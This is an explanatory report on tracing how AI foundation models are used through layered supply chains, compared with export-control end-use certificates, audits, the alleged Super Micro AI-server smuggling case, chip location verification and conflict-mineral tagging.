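# Tracing How AI Foundation Models Are Used Through Layered Product Supply Chains

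## What is an AI model's supply chain, and what does tracing use through it mean?

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt or build into many products. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Training one takes more data, computing power and expertise than most organisations have, so a hospital or bank that wants one normally gets it from someone else, often through several firms. A doctor who dictates a note into an app may be using a model from a company whose name appears nowhere in the app.

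Those firms and the links between them make up the model's supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a network in which upstream organisations supply something that downstream organisations need for their AI work. The network runs from chip makers and data labellers to the people who use finished products. Tracing a model's use covers only the part from the finished model onward. It means finding out who has access to the model, through whom, in which product and for what purpose.

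### The firms between developer and user

The developer trains the model. A cloud host runs it on its own servers and sells access; Amazon, Microsoft and Google all do this for their own models and other companies'. An aggregator offers many developers' models through one account. A reseller sells access or finished products supplied by other companies. Some firms fine-tune existing models, which means training them further on chosen data to do a particular job better. An application builder sells a product containing someone else's model, and a deploying organisation, such as a clinic or a university, uses that product.

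Few chains contain all of these, and many firms fill several roles. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, gave two early cases: exam-proctoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition, and copywriting software that repackaged OpenAI's GPT-3. Larger companies use intermediaries too. In the dataset that Cen and colleagues assembled, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The routes also change over time. OpenAI ran exclusively on Azure in 2023, but the 2026 dataset shows it also serving models through Google Cloud.

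### Three kinds of access

What people can trace depends largely on who holds the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

With API access, the weights stay on the host's servers, and the customer's software sends requests and receives answers. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing AI agents to their owners, assumes a host that logs the input, output, time, session and account for each request. The host sees only what crosses the API, so it cannot observe what the customer's software did to a text before sending it or what it does with the answer.

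Real logs may contain less than that, and the developer may not have them. They can also differ greatly between customers of the same host. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to many developers' models through Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock customers choose whether AWS keeps their prompts and outputs. Under the strictest setting, AWS doesn't write them to durable storage or share them with the developer. But certain models require a setting that lets AWS keep the data and share it with the developer. AWS may also run automated checks for breaches of its own terms or the developer's, and in limited cases it may store or review what customers send, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

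If a customer orders fine-tuning from a host, the new weights stay on the host's servers, and the host knows which account ordered the work and which model it started from. If a firm fine-tunes a model on its own machines, that firm holds the weights and any logs.

Open weights are model parameters that a developer publishes for download. Anyone can then run or change the model, and any logs belong to whoever runs the copy. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) found that openly released models, datasets and applications were often not monitored at all. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing models in use and treats copies on local hardware as a gap in measures that depend on commercial providers. Use of an open-weight model can still be logged if a cloud company hosts it and sells API access, but the company has the record of requests, not the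 developer.

### A clinic's note-taking app

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes a health-care app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains the language model, and the app's maker fine-tunes it on data from two unrelated hospitals. A realistic chain would include a few more firms. Suppose the app's maker fine-tunes the model on a cloud company's servers and keeps it there, and a reseller of medical software sells the finished app to a clinic.

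When a doctor records a visit, the app sends the transcript and the app builder's standing instructions to the cloud company and gets back a draft note. Payments take a different route, from the clinic to the reseller, then to the app builder, the cloud company and finally the developer. So the reseller knows the clinic but handles none of its requests, while the cloud company handles every request but has only the app builder's name on the account.

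| Firm | What it normally knows | What it may well not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The cloud company, and whatever data or reports the cloud company shares | The app, the reseller and the clinic |
| Cloud company | The app builder's account, the base model, the fine-tune and the number of requests; their contents if it keeps them | Which clinic or doctor sent a request |
| App builder | The base model's name, its own fine-tuning data and instructions, and the accounts that sign in to the app | How the developer trained the base model |
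| Reseller | The clinic's name and its subscription | What doctors send, and perhaps which model is inside the app |
| Clinic | The app, the reseller, and its own doctors and patients | Which version of which model wrote a note, and who altered it |

A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but may know nothing about the chain beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon". The developer is four steps from the clinic along the chain of payments.

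An organisation can also know its neighbour's name without knowing what the neighbour has done to the model. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of system prompts (the standing instructions that firms add to a model), says that each organisation in a chain can add its own prompts and see only those. That is probably too strong for the cloud company here, since the app builder's instructions reach its servers with every request, but it does describe the clinic's position. If the app builder tells the model to keep notes under 200 words and the model leaves out an allergy as a result, the clinic sees a short note and can't tell why.

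### Forward and backward tracing

Suppose the developer discovers that one version of the model sometimes drops the word "no", so that "no chest pain" becomes "chest pain". Someone has to reach every clinic whose notes came from that version. Following a product from its maker to its users is called forward tracing. If a clinic notices the errors first, it has to work back through the app and the fine-tuned model to whoever can find the cause, which is called backward tracing.

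Bommasani and colleagues compare tracing to car recalls. When a batch of brakes is substandard, established rules require a recall of the cars that contain them. When cars from several makers develop the same fault, investigators can look for a part they share. When they wrote, the US road safety regulator had recalled more than 390 million cars on safety grounds since a 1966 law. AI had no comparable regulator or channel for passing on warnings. If someone showed that an attacker had tampered with LAION-5B, the image collection used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, it was unclear how firms that had built on Stable Diffusion would find out.

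Older tracing systems differ in the direction they trace. Export control mainly traces forward, because a government wants to know where a sensitive machine goes after the sale. The government may ask for an end-use certificate, a signed statement of who will use the goods and for what. Mineral schemes mainly trace backward, from a manufacturer's metal toward the mine. Food recalls need both directions. Investigators work back from sick customers to a farm or factory, then forward to every shop that received the same batch.

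Forward and backward tracing are hard for different reasons with AI models. Forward tracing has no natural end, because people keep building new products on a popular model after its release. Bommasani and colleagues dealt with this by recording what each product or model was built from, rather than trying to list everything later built from it.

Backward tracing has an end, but the contributions to a fine-tuned model do not stay separate the way a brake does in a finished car. Hopkins and colleagues compare the mixture to a blended soup. They also state formally that two different sets of ancestors and training steps can produce a model with the same behaviour, so behaviour alone may not identify the ancestry. Tracing therefore needs written records, which are often missing for open models.

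Those records also need dates. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. If a host updated the model between Monday's note and Friday's complaint, the clinic would need to know which version was running on Monday.

### What tracing is for

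Tracing can serve at least five purposes, and they call for quite different records.

Warning users of a defect requires the least information. No firm has to see the whole chain, as long as each one knows its direct customers and forwards the warning. The developer doesn't need the clinic's name, let alone a patient's transcript. But if one firm fails to forward the warning, it won't reach anyone below that firm.

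Assigning responsibility after harm takes far more detail: the model version, the instructions in force and who had changed what. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, describe a "nobody's fault" environment in which the downstream firm blames the model, the upstream firm blames how the downstream firm integrated it, and the injured person goes from one support desk to the next. Better records would help, but only up to a point. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that firms keep knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality, and that some risks arise only when several firms' technologies interact. In such a case, a complete trace would identify everyone involved but would not settle who was at fault.

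Measuring use, such as how many clinics rely on one model, requires counts more than names. A host can easily count API requests, but that count won't show how many clinics use the model through one account. Nobody can count uses of private copies of an open-weights model.

The last two purposes are enforcing licence terms and keeping out forbidden users, such as companies under sanctions. In these cases, the person being traced may have good reason to hide. In 2023 Cobbe and colleagues found that AI services typically made few, if any, checks on who their API customers were or what they intended. They suggested "know your customer" (KYC) checks like those banks carry out, but conceded that these would let a provider see only a step or two further along the chain. Ansari reaches a similar judgement about governance measures in general. Fifteen of the twenty measures can already use commercially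 available technology, but they are ready only for cases where the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. None is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. A system that delivers defect warnings well could therefore be nearly worthless for enforcing sanctions.

### How researchers have mapped the chains

Outsiders have had to piece the chains together from public documents. The first large attempt was Ecosystem Graphs, which by March 2023 linked 262 datasets, models and applications from 63 organisations through 356 dependencies. Bommasani and colleagues compiled it by hand from research papers, news articles, press releases and similar sources. Research models were fairly easy to place in the graph, but the dependencies of many commercial products were almost entirely unknown. More than a dozen products built on GPT-4 appeared in a single week during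 the work.

Cen and colleagues have since automated this mapping. Their software searches Google month by month for deals involving 36 model providers, and a language model extracts the relationships from the pages it finds. The resulting map covers about 9,700 organisations and draws on more than 13,000 documents from November 2022 to October 2026. The researchers checked 50 relationships against their sources. Of these, 45 were correct on every field, one had the wrong status, and four could no longer be checked. The extraction seems sound, but the coverage is incomplete. About 80% of the relationships rest on a single document in a given month, private deals are absent, and the map is densest around the large providers. A reseller's contract with one clinic would almost certainly be missing. The map also doesn't show what a company does with the model it gets from another company.

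Hopkins and colleagues asked what happens to information that firms do pass along. Their example is a hiring tool that relies on other companies' models to process applications, and whose maker must explain each decision. The maker can examine its own model but not its suppliers', so it has to combine their explanations with its own. An explanation here is a list of numbers estimating how much a small change in each input would alter the result. Each firm's estimate contains some error. For a straight chain of *d* models, the researchers prove that the expected squared error at the bottom is at most

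*a*^(*d*−1) × *e* + *b* × (1 + *a* + … + *a*^(*d*−2)),

where *e* is the error at the top, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the models and on the size of each firm's own error. If *a* is greater than one, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

Simulations with small neural networks gave similar results. As the chain got longer or each model drew on more suppliers, the combined explanation differed more from the one that a single firm with access to every model would have produced. Rejected applicants who followed the combined explanation would also have had to change more about themselves to get a different result.

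These were toy models on artificial data, and the theorem covers one numerical type of explanation, so the size of the effect in a real product is unknown. The effect also depends on what the firms pass along. An account number or a model version can pass through five firms intact if each one copies it. Hopkins and colleagues measured losses that arise when each firm has to estimate something about its own model and the next firm builds on that estimate. In the clinic's case, the name of the model that wrote the note could reach the doctor unchanged, but an explanation of why the model left out the allergy would be much less reliable by then.

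## What do end-use certificates and checks establish in export control?

Export control is a form of forward tracing made difficult by buyers who sometimes have good reason to lie. Governments have mostly applied it to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses and now include advanced AI chips. They usually combine paperwork before the sale with occasional visits to the buyer.

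### The paperwork before a sale

The process starts with a statement from the buyer. If a foreign government is buying weapons, the exporter normally has to obtain an end-use certificate (also called an end-user certificate) from that government. *End-User Certificates* (Bromley and Griffiths, 2010), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists the certificate's minimum contents as the goods, the destination country and the end user. Guidelines from the European Union and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, also call for the exporter's details, the quantity or value of the goods, the name and position of the person signing, and a promise to use the goods only for the declared purpose. If the buyer is a private company, it signs its own statement, and its government may add an import licence or import certificate.

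Many certificates also contain a promise about resale. Small Arms Survey's *Who's Buying?*, a 2008 study of how arms exporters check their customers, lists versions ranging from a complete ban on re-export to a requirement only to notify the exporting country.

A genuine end-use certificate establishes that someone with authority signed a promise about a future use, but not that the signer meant to keep it. A developer gets much the same kind of evidence when it asks an API customer to describe its planned product.

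The exporter submits the certificate with its licence application, and officials then check it. *The Arms Trade Treaty* (Domit, Stohl and colleagues, 2025) divides this check into authentication and verification. Authentication means checking that the document is real, for instance by asking the issuing government about the signature and stamp. Verification means checking that the information in it is true and that the stated buyer and use are credible. An authentic certificate can still fail verification, for example when a minister signs one for rifles that the country's army will never receive.

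Sweden tried to make authentication easier by printing its own certificates on banknote paper. According to Bromley and Griffiths, the foreign customer filled one in, and a signed copy came back through the Swedish embassy. These certificates are harder to forge, but the customer still supplies the information on them.

Officials also look for red flags, meaning details that should prompt a closer look. Examples from Domit and colleagues include two certificates with the same reference number, a buyer described only as "Government", a missing address, an outdated letterhead, and an order for weapons that the buyer's army isn't known to use. Many red flags come from poor administration, so they don't prove fraud, and a careful smuggler can avoid most of them.

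Licensing officers have still missed many of them. Conflict Armament Research, which documents weapons in war zones and traces them back to their suppliers, analysed 75 end-use documents received from 15 countries, all related to diverted arms or ammunition. Only 35 clearly named the exporting company, and only 14 gave its full address. Nearly half had no unique reference number, and one authority had put the same number on two documents five years apart. Almost all contained a promise not to re-export, but in 19 different wordings. The organisation's summary, *End-User Documentation*, describes certification practices as "deeply inconsistent".

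In these cases, deliveries went ahead even though the paperwork lacked basic facts. The sample includes only paperwork for diverted arms, so the figures don't measure how common such gaps are in honest trade.

### Visits before and after shipment

The United States supplements the paperwork with visits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers the export rules for dual-use goods, calls these visits end-use checks. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes two kinds.

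A pre-license check takes place before the goods ship and establishes whether the buyer is legitimate. An officer can see whether the company exists at the address on the application and whether it looks like a business that would need the machine it has ordered, but can't verify what the company intends to do with the machine.

If BIS grants the licence, the exporter ships the goods, and the invoice and air waybill record what the exporter declared and where the carrier was to take it. Some governments also ask the importing country for a delivery verification certificate, which officially confirms that the shipment arrived. None of these documents covers what happens after arrival. According to Small Arms Survey, once a smuggler has a licence, it is usually fairly easy to move weapons past the exporting country's customs and on to an undeclared destination.

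A post-shipment verification is a visit after delivery. Specialists at BIS pick a shipment by going through shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports. An export control officer then visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and whether the buyer is using them as declared. The officer reports back, and a supervisor settles on one of three ratings:

- Favourable: the buyer is using the item in line with the licence and the export rules.
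- Unfavourable: the officer found signs of a breach, such as diversion to another user or place.
- Unverified: the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the buyer didn't cooperate or the officer couldn't find the business or the item.

A favourable rating is the best evidence of actual use that the process produces, but it rests on one visit, which BIS normally announces to the foreign government or the company in advance. The buyer could move the goods afterwards. The officer also has to confirm that the goods on site are the ones the exporter shipped, often by comparing serial numbers.

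An unverified rating is harder to interpret because it can be given to a company that has vanished or to one that merely restricts access to a building.

### How smugglers get through

A forger needs no help from anyone in the supposed buyer's country to produce a certificate. Domit and colleagues recount that in 2006 United Nations investigators obtained a certificate, apparently from Burkina Faso, for 450,000 rounds of ammunition and 200 rockets. The forger had worked from a genuine certificate with the same date and reference number. The broker named on it, IVH Trading, had close links to a Hungarian firm with no licence to broker arms and to a Seychelles company no longer on the corporate register. Its supposed director was a retired Ukrainian air force officer whose identity seems to have been stolen. Burkina Faso's government confirmed that the certificate was false, but the investigators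 did not identify the real buyer.

Much cruder forgeries have also worked. A Polish licensing officer once approved a weapons sale to the People's Democratic Republic of Yemen, a state that had ceased to exist two years earlier. The weapons were intended for Croatia.

A call to the government named on the paper would expose either forgery. It would also expose many certificates bought from corrupt officials. One observer told Small Arms Survey that a certificate cost about $200 from Rwanda and $2,000 from Chad. For that money, the official signed the document but wouldn't vouch for it if a foreign licensing officer asked. More rarely, for a much higher fee, sometimes a percentage of the deal, the official also agreed to tell anyone who called that the sale was genuine. Checking with the importing government then can't expose the fraud, because the person who answers is part of it.

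The 2003 Rwandan certificate was on Defence Ministry letterhead and had an authorised signature, but the official had left out the date, the supplier and the description of the goods. The trafficker could fill in the missing details later, or copy the certificate and use it for several deals. Bromley and Griffiths found similar gaps in documents that appeared to come from Equatorial Guinea and Chad. Neither document identified the exporter, so several brokers could have presented the same one in several countries.

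Another approach is to place a front company or broker between the exporter and the real buyer. Relays work similarly, forwarding many users' requests to an AI model through accounts in other names. In a case that Conflict Armament Research investigated in 2016, a European government approved an ammunition export even though someone had blacked out the broker's name on the certificate. An armed group in South Kordofan, Sudan, later had the ammunition.

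Import papers from governments with strict laws can also mislead an exporter. In early 2005 the Bosnian authorities and the EU's military force in Bosnia received a Swiss import certificate for 30,000 assault rifles, 59 million rounds of ammunition and other weapons. Bromley and Griffiths report that 4,272 of the rifles, and perhaps some machine guns, went to Switzerland. The rest of the arms exported under that certificate went to government forces in Iraq. The Swiss broker denied involvement in those shipments and said someone else had used the papers. British import licences helped secure a separate transfer of more than 100,000 rifles and other weapons. At least 78,000 of the rifles reached Britain, but at least one shipment went to Iraq. In both cases the papers recorded an intention to import, and the officials in Bosnia had to trust that the weapons would go to the country named in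 them.

Goods are sometimes diverted after the buyer named on a genuine certificate has received them. In 2003, Switzerland exported more than 225,000 grenades to a Middle Eastern country whose government had signed a promise not to re-export them. The following year, that government gave some of them to another country, which later lost them. In 2021, an investigation team documented a Swiss-made grenade of this kind in Syria's Aleppo province.

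The promise hadn't defined "re-export" or specified whether it covered gifts. Switzerland changed the wording in 2012 and began systematic on-site checks in 2013. Its officials try to see every delivered item and compare the serial numbers with the delivery list.

Retransfer can also happen too quickly for an occasional visit to catch it. An anti-tank missile tube from a Bulgarian factory left for the United States on 12 December 2015 with a certificate naming the United States as the end user. Conflict Armament Research documented it in Ramadi, Iraq, 68 days later. Islamic State fighters had been capturing weapons that the United States and Saudi Arabia had supplied to Syrian opposition forces.

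In another case, UN investigators obtained a Libyan armed force's purchase contract for attack helicopters. Seven of the serial numbers matched helicopters that Czechia had sold to the United Arab Emirates in 2015 on condition that they stay there. Export controls had failed to keep the helicopters with the authorised buyer, but investigators could still use the exporters' records to trace them back to the original sale. Such tracing depends on somebody finding the weapon or a document about it.

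### What auditors found about American checks

BIS visits very few buyers. For fiscal years 2020 to 2024, it approved 642 post-shipment verifications for 9,349,553 exports to China and Hong Kong, or about one for every 14,600 exports. The Commerce Department's inspector general reported these figures in June 2026 and found that 99 of the 642 verifications were still open in BIS's case system. Officers had never carried out 23 of those 99, so at most 619 visits took place.

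In most of the other 76 open cases, a visit had taken place but staff hadn't processed the result. BIS guidance gives a specialist ten days to send a favourable result to a supervisor and five days for the other two ratings. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, staff hadn't put Chinese companies with bad results on BIS's internal watch list, which triggers closer screening of later licence applications. In five, they hadn't opened an investigative lead. The case system couldn't send reminders, so supervisors had to check the records one by one, and managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors.

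BIS agreed to both of the auditors' recommendations but disputed the finding that it had not done enough to enforce the controls, on the grounds that visits are only one part of enforcement. The comparison with total exports also understates coverage of sensitive shipments because, as BIS pointed out in response to an earlier audit, most American exports fall outside its authority. BIS must therefore check more than one in 14,600 sensitive shipments, though the audit doesn't estimate the proportion.

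That earlier audit, the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), published in May, looked more closely at how BIS chooses which shipments to check. It covers 676 checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023 that BIS had recorded as mainly about Russia or Belarus. BIS refuses licences for high-risk goods to both countries, so its specialists looked for shipments to other countries that someone might send on to Russia or Belarus.

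| Fiscal year | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both | 544 | 38 | 94 | 676 |

BIS argued that the checks were effective because almost 20% had not been favourable. That figure combines unfavourable checks, in which officers found signs of a breach (about 6%), with unverified checks, which they couldn't complete (another 14%).

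The auditors found that the specialists picked the shipments inconsistently. BIS has targeting priorities in writing, but most of the specialists didn't know about them or didn't use them. One searched transactions from the past year, while another went back five years. None carried out a risk assessment or kept records of the analysis behind their choices. Much of the work was searching millions of shipping records by hand, which a senior official compared to looking for a needle in a haystack. Auditors had also reported inconsistent selection methods in 2020.

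Record-keeping was no better after the visits. The auditors examined 157 of the checks, including all the unfavourable and unverified ones, and found that 111 lacked supporting records in the case system. Staff later produced documents for many of these, but for seven checks they found none, not even the officer's trip report. Of the 94 unverified checks, 15 had not led to a watch list entry, and 19 led to one only after the auditors asked. One company had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to receive the goods, and the visiting officer recommended it for the public Unverified List, but nobody followed this up.

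BIS rejected a recommendation to determine how many high-risk shipments it should check. It had 11 export control officers abroad at the time and feared that a numerical target would make them rush. The auditors replied that BIS already sets annual targets for checks. BIS's concern is understandable, but having so few officers also makes it more important to choose the right shipments to check.

### How likely is a check to find a diverted shipment?

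Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on that choice. In fiscal 2024, BIS selected 174 of 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong for verification. Suppose that smugglers had diverted 1,000 of those exports. This number is invented, since nobody knows the real one. If BIS had picked shipments at random, each pick would have had about a 0.056% chance of landing on a diverted shipment. The chance of picking at least one would have been

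1 − (1 − 1,000 / 1,786,369)^174 ≈ 0.09,

or about 9%. For a 95% chance, BIS would have needed roughly 5,350 random checks, about 30 times as many as it selected.

BIS targets its checks rather than picking shipments at random. Suppose its specialists can narrow the exports down to 20,000 shipments of sensitive goods to buyers with some warning sign, and 800 of the 1,000 diverted shipments are among them. One in 25 picks would then be a diverted shipment, and BIS would be almost certain to check several. But if the smugglers know what looks suspicious and avoid it, only five of their shipments might be in the group, and targeting would then do worse than picking at random.

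| How BIS picks 174 shipments | Diverted shipments in the group | Chance of checking at least one | Average number checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all exports | 1,000 of 1,786,369 | 9% | 0.1 |
| From a well-chosen group | 800 of 20,000 | Over 99% | 7 |
| From a badly chosen group | 5 of 20,000 | 4% | 0.04 |

Even with good targeting, officers would check only about seven of the 1,000 diverted shipments. Those checks could expose many more, because one buyer may receive hundreds of shipments, and a single unfavourable visit could lead investigators to that buyer's other shipments.

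It is hard to tell which row of the table is closest to BIS's actual performance. The 6% rate of unfavourable results in the Russia-related checks is far above what random selection would produce if diversion is rare, so the specialists' choices probably helped. But the auditors concluded that BIS had no real way to measure how much its checks improve compliance. BIS also can't tell from a high rate among the shipments it checks how many diverted ones it didn't check.

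The calculation also assumes that an officer who visits the right buyer will recognise the diversion. If the buyer deceives the officer, the officer may give a favourable rating to a shipment that has already been diverted.

### The Super Micro case

American prosecutors say that smugglers of AI servers attempted this kind of deception. In March 2026 they charged three people with ties to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker: its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The details below are allegations from the indictment, as summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

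The servers contained Nvidia chips that exporters may not send to China without a licence, and nobody involved had one. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and had executives of a company in Southeast Asia order the servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to the Southeast Asian company. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and the company's executives prepared false records naming the company as the end user to get the orders past the manufacturer's compliance staff.

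The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. In a few weeks in April and May 2025, at least $510 million worth went to China.

The manufacturer's compliance staff read the papers and, in August 2025, audited a warehouse where the company was supposedly storing its servers. The defendants had filled storage sites with thousands of dummies, physical copies that didn't work. They later set up some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. Before that visit, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, then packed the dummies into the manufacturer's boxes. The warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded them. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, dates this to December 2025 and adds that, according to the indictment, Sun made false statements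 to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

If the allegations are true, the company named in the false papers existed and did take delivery. A visit to its offices before the sale might have found nothing wrong, and a delivery certificate would have been accurate. After the sale, the inspectors had to rely on boxes and serial numbers that the people under inspection had prepared.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court by October. Liaw's trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling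 Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Super Micro, which is not a defendant, has said that its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme and that it is cooperating with investigators.

The case grew again on 8 December 2026, when prosecutors unsealed an expanded indictment against a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. They accuse him of helping to finance server purchases for the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed and its customers, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang Said 'Diversion Is Not Acceptable.'* (2026). PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse Shao, an electronics executive, of conspiring with other businessmen to divert the servers to China.

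### Proposed remedies

Bromley and Griffiths recommended that governments exchange sample end-use certificates and the contact details of the officials who issue them, so that a licensing officer can recognise a forgery and knows whom to call. By September 2009, 47 of the 56 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had exchanged samples. Such exchanges help against forgers, but much less against an official who has agreed to confirm a false sale. In a UN debate in 2008, the United States argued that brokers could forge standard certificates too, and that countries needed inspections before and after shipment.

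Buyers can also agree to inspections in advance. In April 2025 the EU amended its arms export rules to state that member states may require end users to accept specific verification mechanisms. For the American checks, the inspector general recommended written methods for choosing shipments, automated screening, and regular reports on unfinished checks. With these changes, officers would visit better-chosen places and someone would be more likely to act on what they find, but the changes wouldn't help an officer tell a working server from a good copy in a sealed box.

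A simple change to the visit might expose dummy servers. An officer could choose some servers from the delivery list, have the buyer switch them on, and test whether the chips inside work. The buyer could still borrow genuine servers for the day, so the officer would also need to confirm that these were the ones on the list.

Location verification would provide some of that evidence from the chip itself, without a visit. In May 2025 members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location verification for exports of advanced chips. One design relies on the time signals take to travel. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its secret cryptographic key and returns it, and the server measures the delay.

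Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the signed answer comes back within 5 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip between them takes at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler who delays the answer can only make the chip look farther away. Real internet connections are slower and less direct, so the method can distinguish Singapore from Shanghai but not one warehouse from another in the same city.

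The dummy servers in the Super Micro case could not have produced a signed answer, because they had no working chips. Servers that had gone to China would have answered too late or not at all. But genuine servers in storage don't answer either, and the Southeast Asian company claimed its servers were in storage. A location rule would have to require owners to switch their chips on from time to time, or treat a long period without answers as a red flag. The second option could make BIS's few visits more productive, because officers could start with buyers whose chips had stopped answering. Anyone who copied the key from a chip could still have another device answer from the approved country.

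Even reliable location data would show only where a chip is. A cloud company could keep its chips in an approved data centre and rent them over the internet to a customer in a country that couldn't legally import them. The chips would pass every location test while running that customer's work, so an investigator would need the cloud company's account records and logs to find out who the customer was and which model was running. A separate US rule addresses this kind of remote access.

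## How well do mineral tags and smelter audits show where ore came from?

Today's systems for tracing minerals back to the mine grew out of the wars in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where armed groups have made money for decades by taxing or seizing gold, cassiterite (tin ore), coltan (tantalum ore) and wolframite (tungsten ore). Traders call the three ores "3T" minerals. Tantalum goes mainly into capacitors, small components that store electric charge in phones, laptops and cars.

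In 2010 the US Congress ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make publicly traded companies report on their use of these minerals. At about the same time, metal traders and smelters were setting up a tagging scheme. Reliable tags would let a manufacturer keep buying from peaceful mines in the region instead of boycotting every mine there.

### From the mine to a company's filing

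The chain of custody, the record of everyone who held the ore, starts at the mine. In Congo, teams that include government officials inspect a mine and clear its ore for export if they find no armed group or child labour there. The clearance can be out of date within a day if fighters arrive after the inspectors leave.

Suppose miners in Rwanda dig 40 kilograms of coltan. An official from the Rwanda Mines, Petroleum and Gas Board weighs the bag, closes it with a numbered tag and records the tag number, the weight and the mine. The tag comes from the International Tin Supply Chain Initiative (ITSCI), long the dominant tracing scheme in Rwanda. If a processor later combines several bags, an official tags the new bag and records which tags it replaces. An exporter collects many bags, usually has a laboratory measure how much tantalum they contain, and ships them with a list of the tag numbers.

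ITSCI staff look for implausible entries, such as a mine selling more than its workers could dig. The scheme publishes these cases as "incidents" and grades them by severity.

The ore goes by road from Rwanda to a port in Tanzania or Kenya. Most exporters sell to trading companies, which sell on to smelters. *Who buys Rwanda’s smuggled coltan?* (2026), an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, found that an exporter and its trading company often had the same owners or directors. The group suspects that such trading companies exist mainly to obscure the route, and its industry contacts agreed.

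An auditor checks how the smelter examines its suppliers. The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an industry body, runs the main audit programme. Manufacturers typically don't see the tags. They ask their suppliers which smelters the metal in their parts came from, compare the names with RMI's list of audited smelters, and report the result to the SEC.

### Why auditors go to the smelters

A smelter uses heat and acid to extract the metal and remove impurities, and it usually mixes ore from many places. After that, nobody can match a piece of tantalum to the bag of ore it came from. The smelter is therefore the last place where someone can compare the ore with its papers.

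There are also few smelters. Global Witness identified eight that processed the bulk of Rwanda's coltan from 2023 to September 2025: six in China, one in Kazakhstan and one in Thailand. A phone maker with thousands of suppliers can't investigate every mine, but it can find out whether a few smelters have passed an audit. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose guidance sets the international standard for this trade, recommends that smelters collect detailed information about their ore and undergo regular audits.

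Rwanda's exporters are nearly as concentrated, with seven companies shipping almost 85% of its coltan over the same period. An inspector at their depots would see the ore sooner, after it had passed through fewer owners. The smelter's auditor gets the papers only after miners, officials, exporters and traders have all had a chance to falsify them.

### The coltan from Rubaya

The mines around Rubaya, a town in eastern Congo, supply about 15% of the world's tantalum. ITSCI stopped tagging there in December 2023, as armed groups moved in. By April 2024 the M23, a rebel movement that Rwanda's army supports, had captured the mines and taken over the coltan trade. Rubaya's ore could no longer leave Congo with valid papers.

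The UN Group of Experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which investigates breaches of UN sanctions for the Security Council, estimated that smugglers still took over 120 tonnes of the ore a month to Rwanda between May and October 2024. That would be more than 720 tonnes in six months. Reuters' *Congo rebels muddy minerals market with illegal Rwanda exports, says UN report* (2025) gives a much lower figure from the experts' work, at least 150 tonnes for the year. The figures could both be right because 150 tonnes is a minimum, but the gap is a reason to treat 120 tonnes a month as an estimate rather than a measurement.

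Later investigations support the main finding. *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at ‘unprecedented levels’, UN says* reports that in 2025 the UN experts described smuggling at "unprecedented levels" and wrote that people in Rwanda mixed the looted ore with local production. Amnesty International also accused the M23 of trafficking coltan and gold to Rwanda, in a September 2026 statement republished by allAfrica as *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026).

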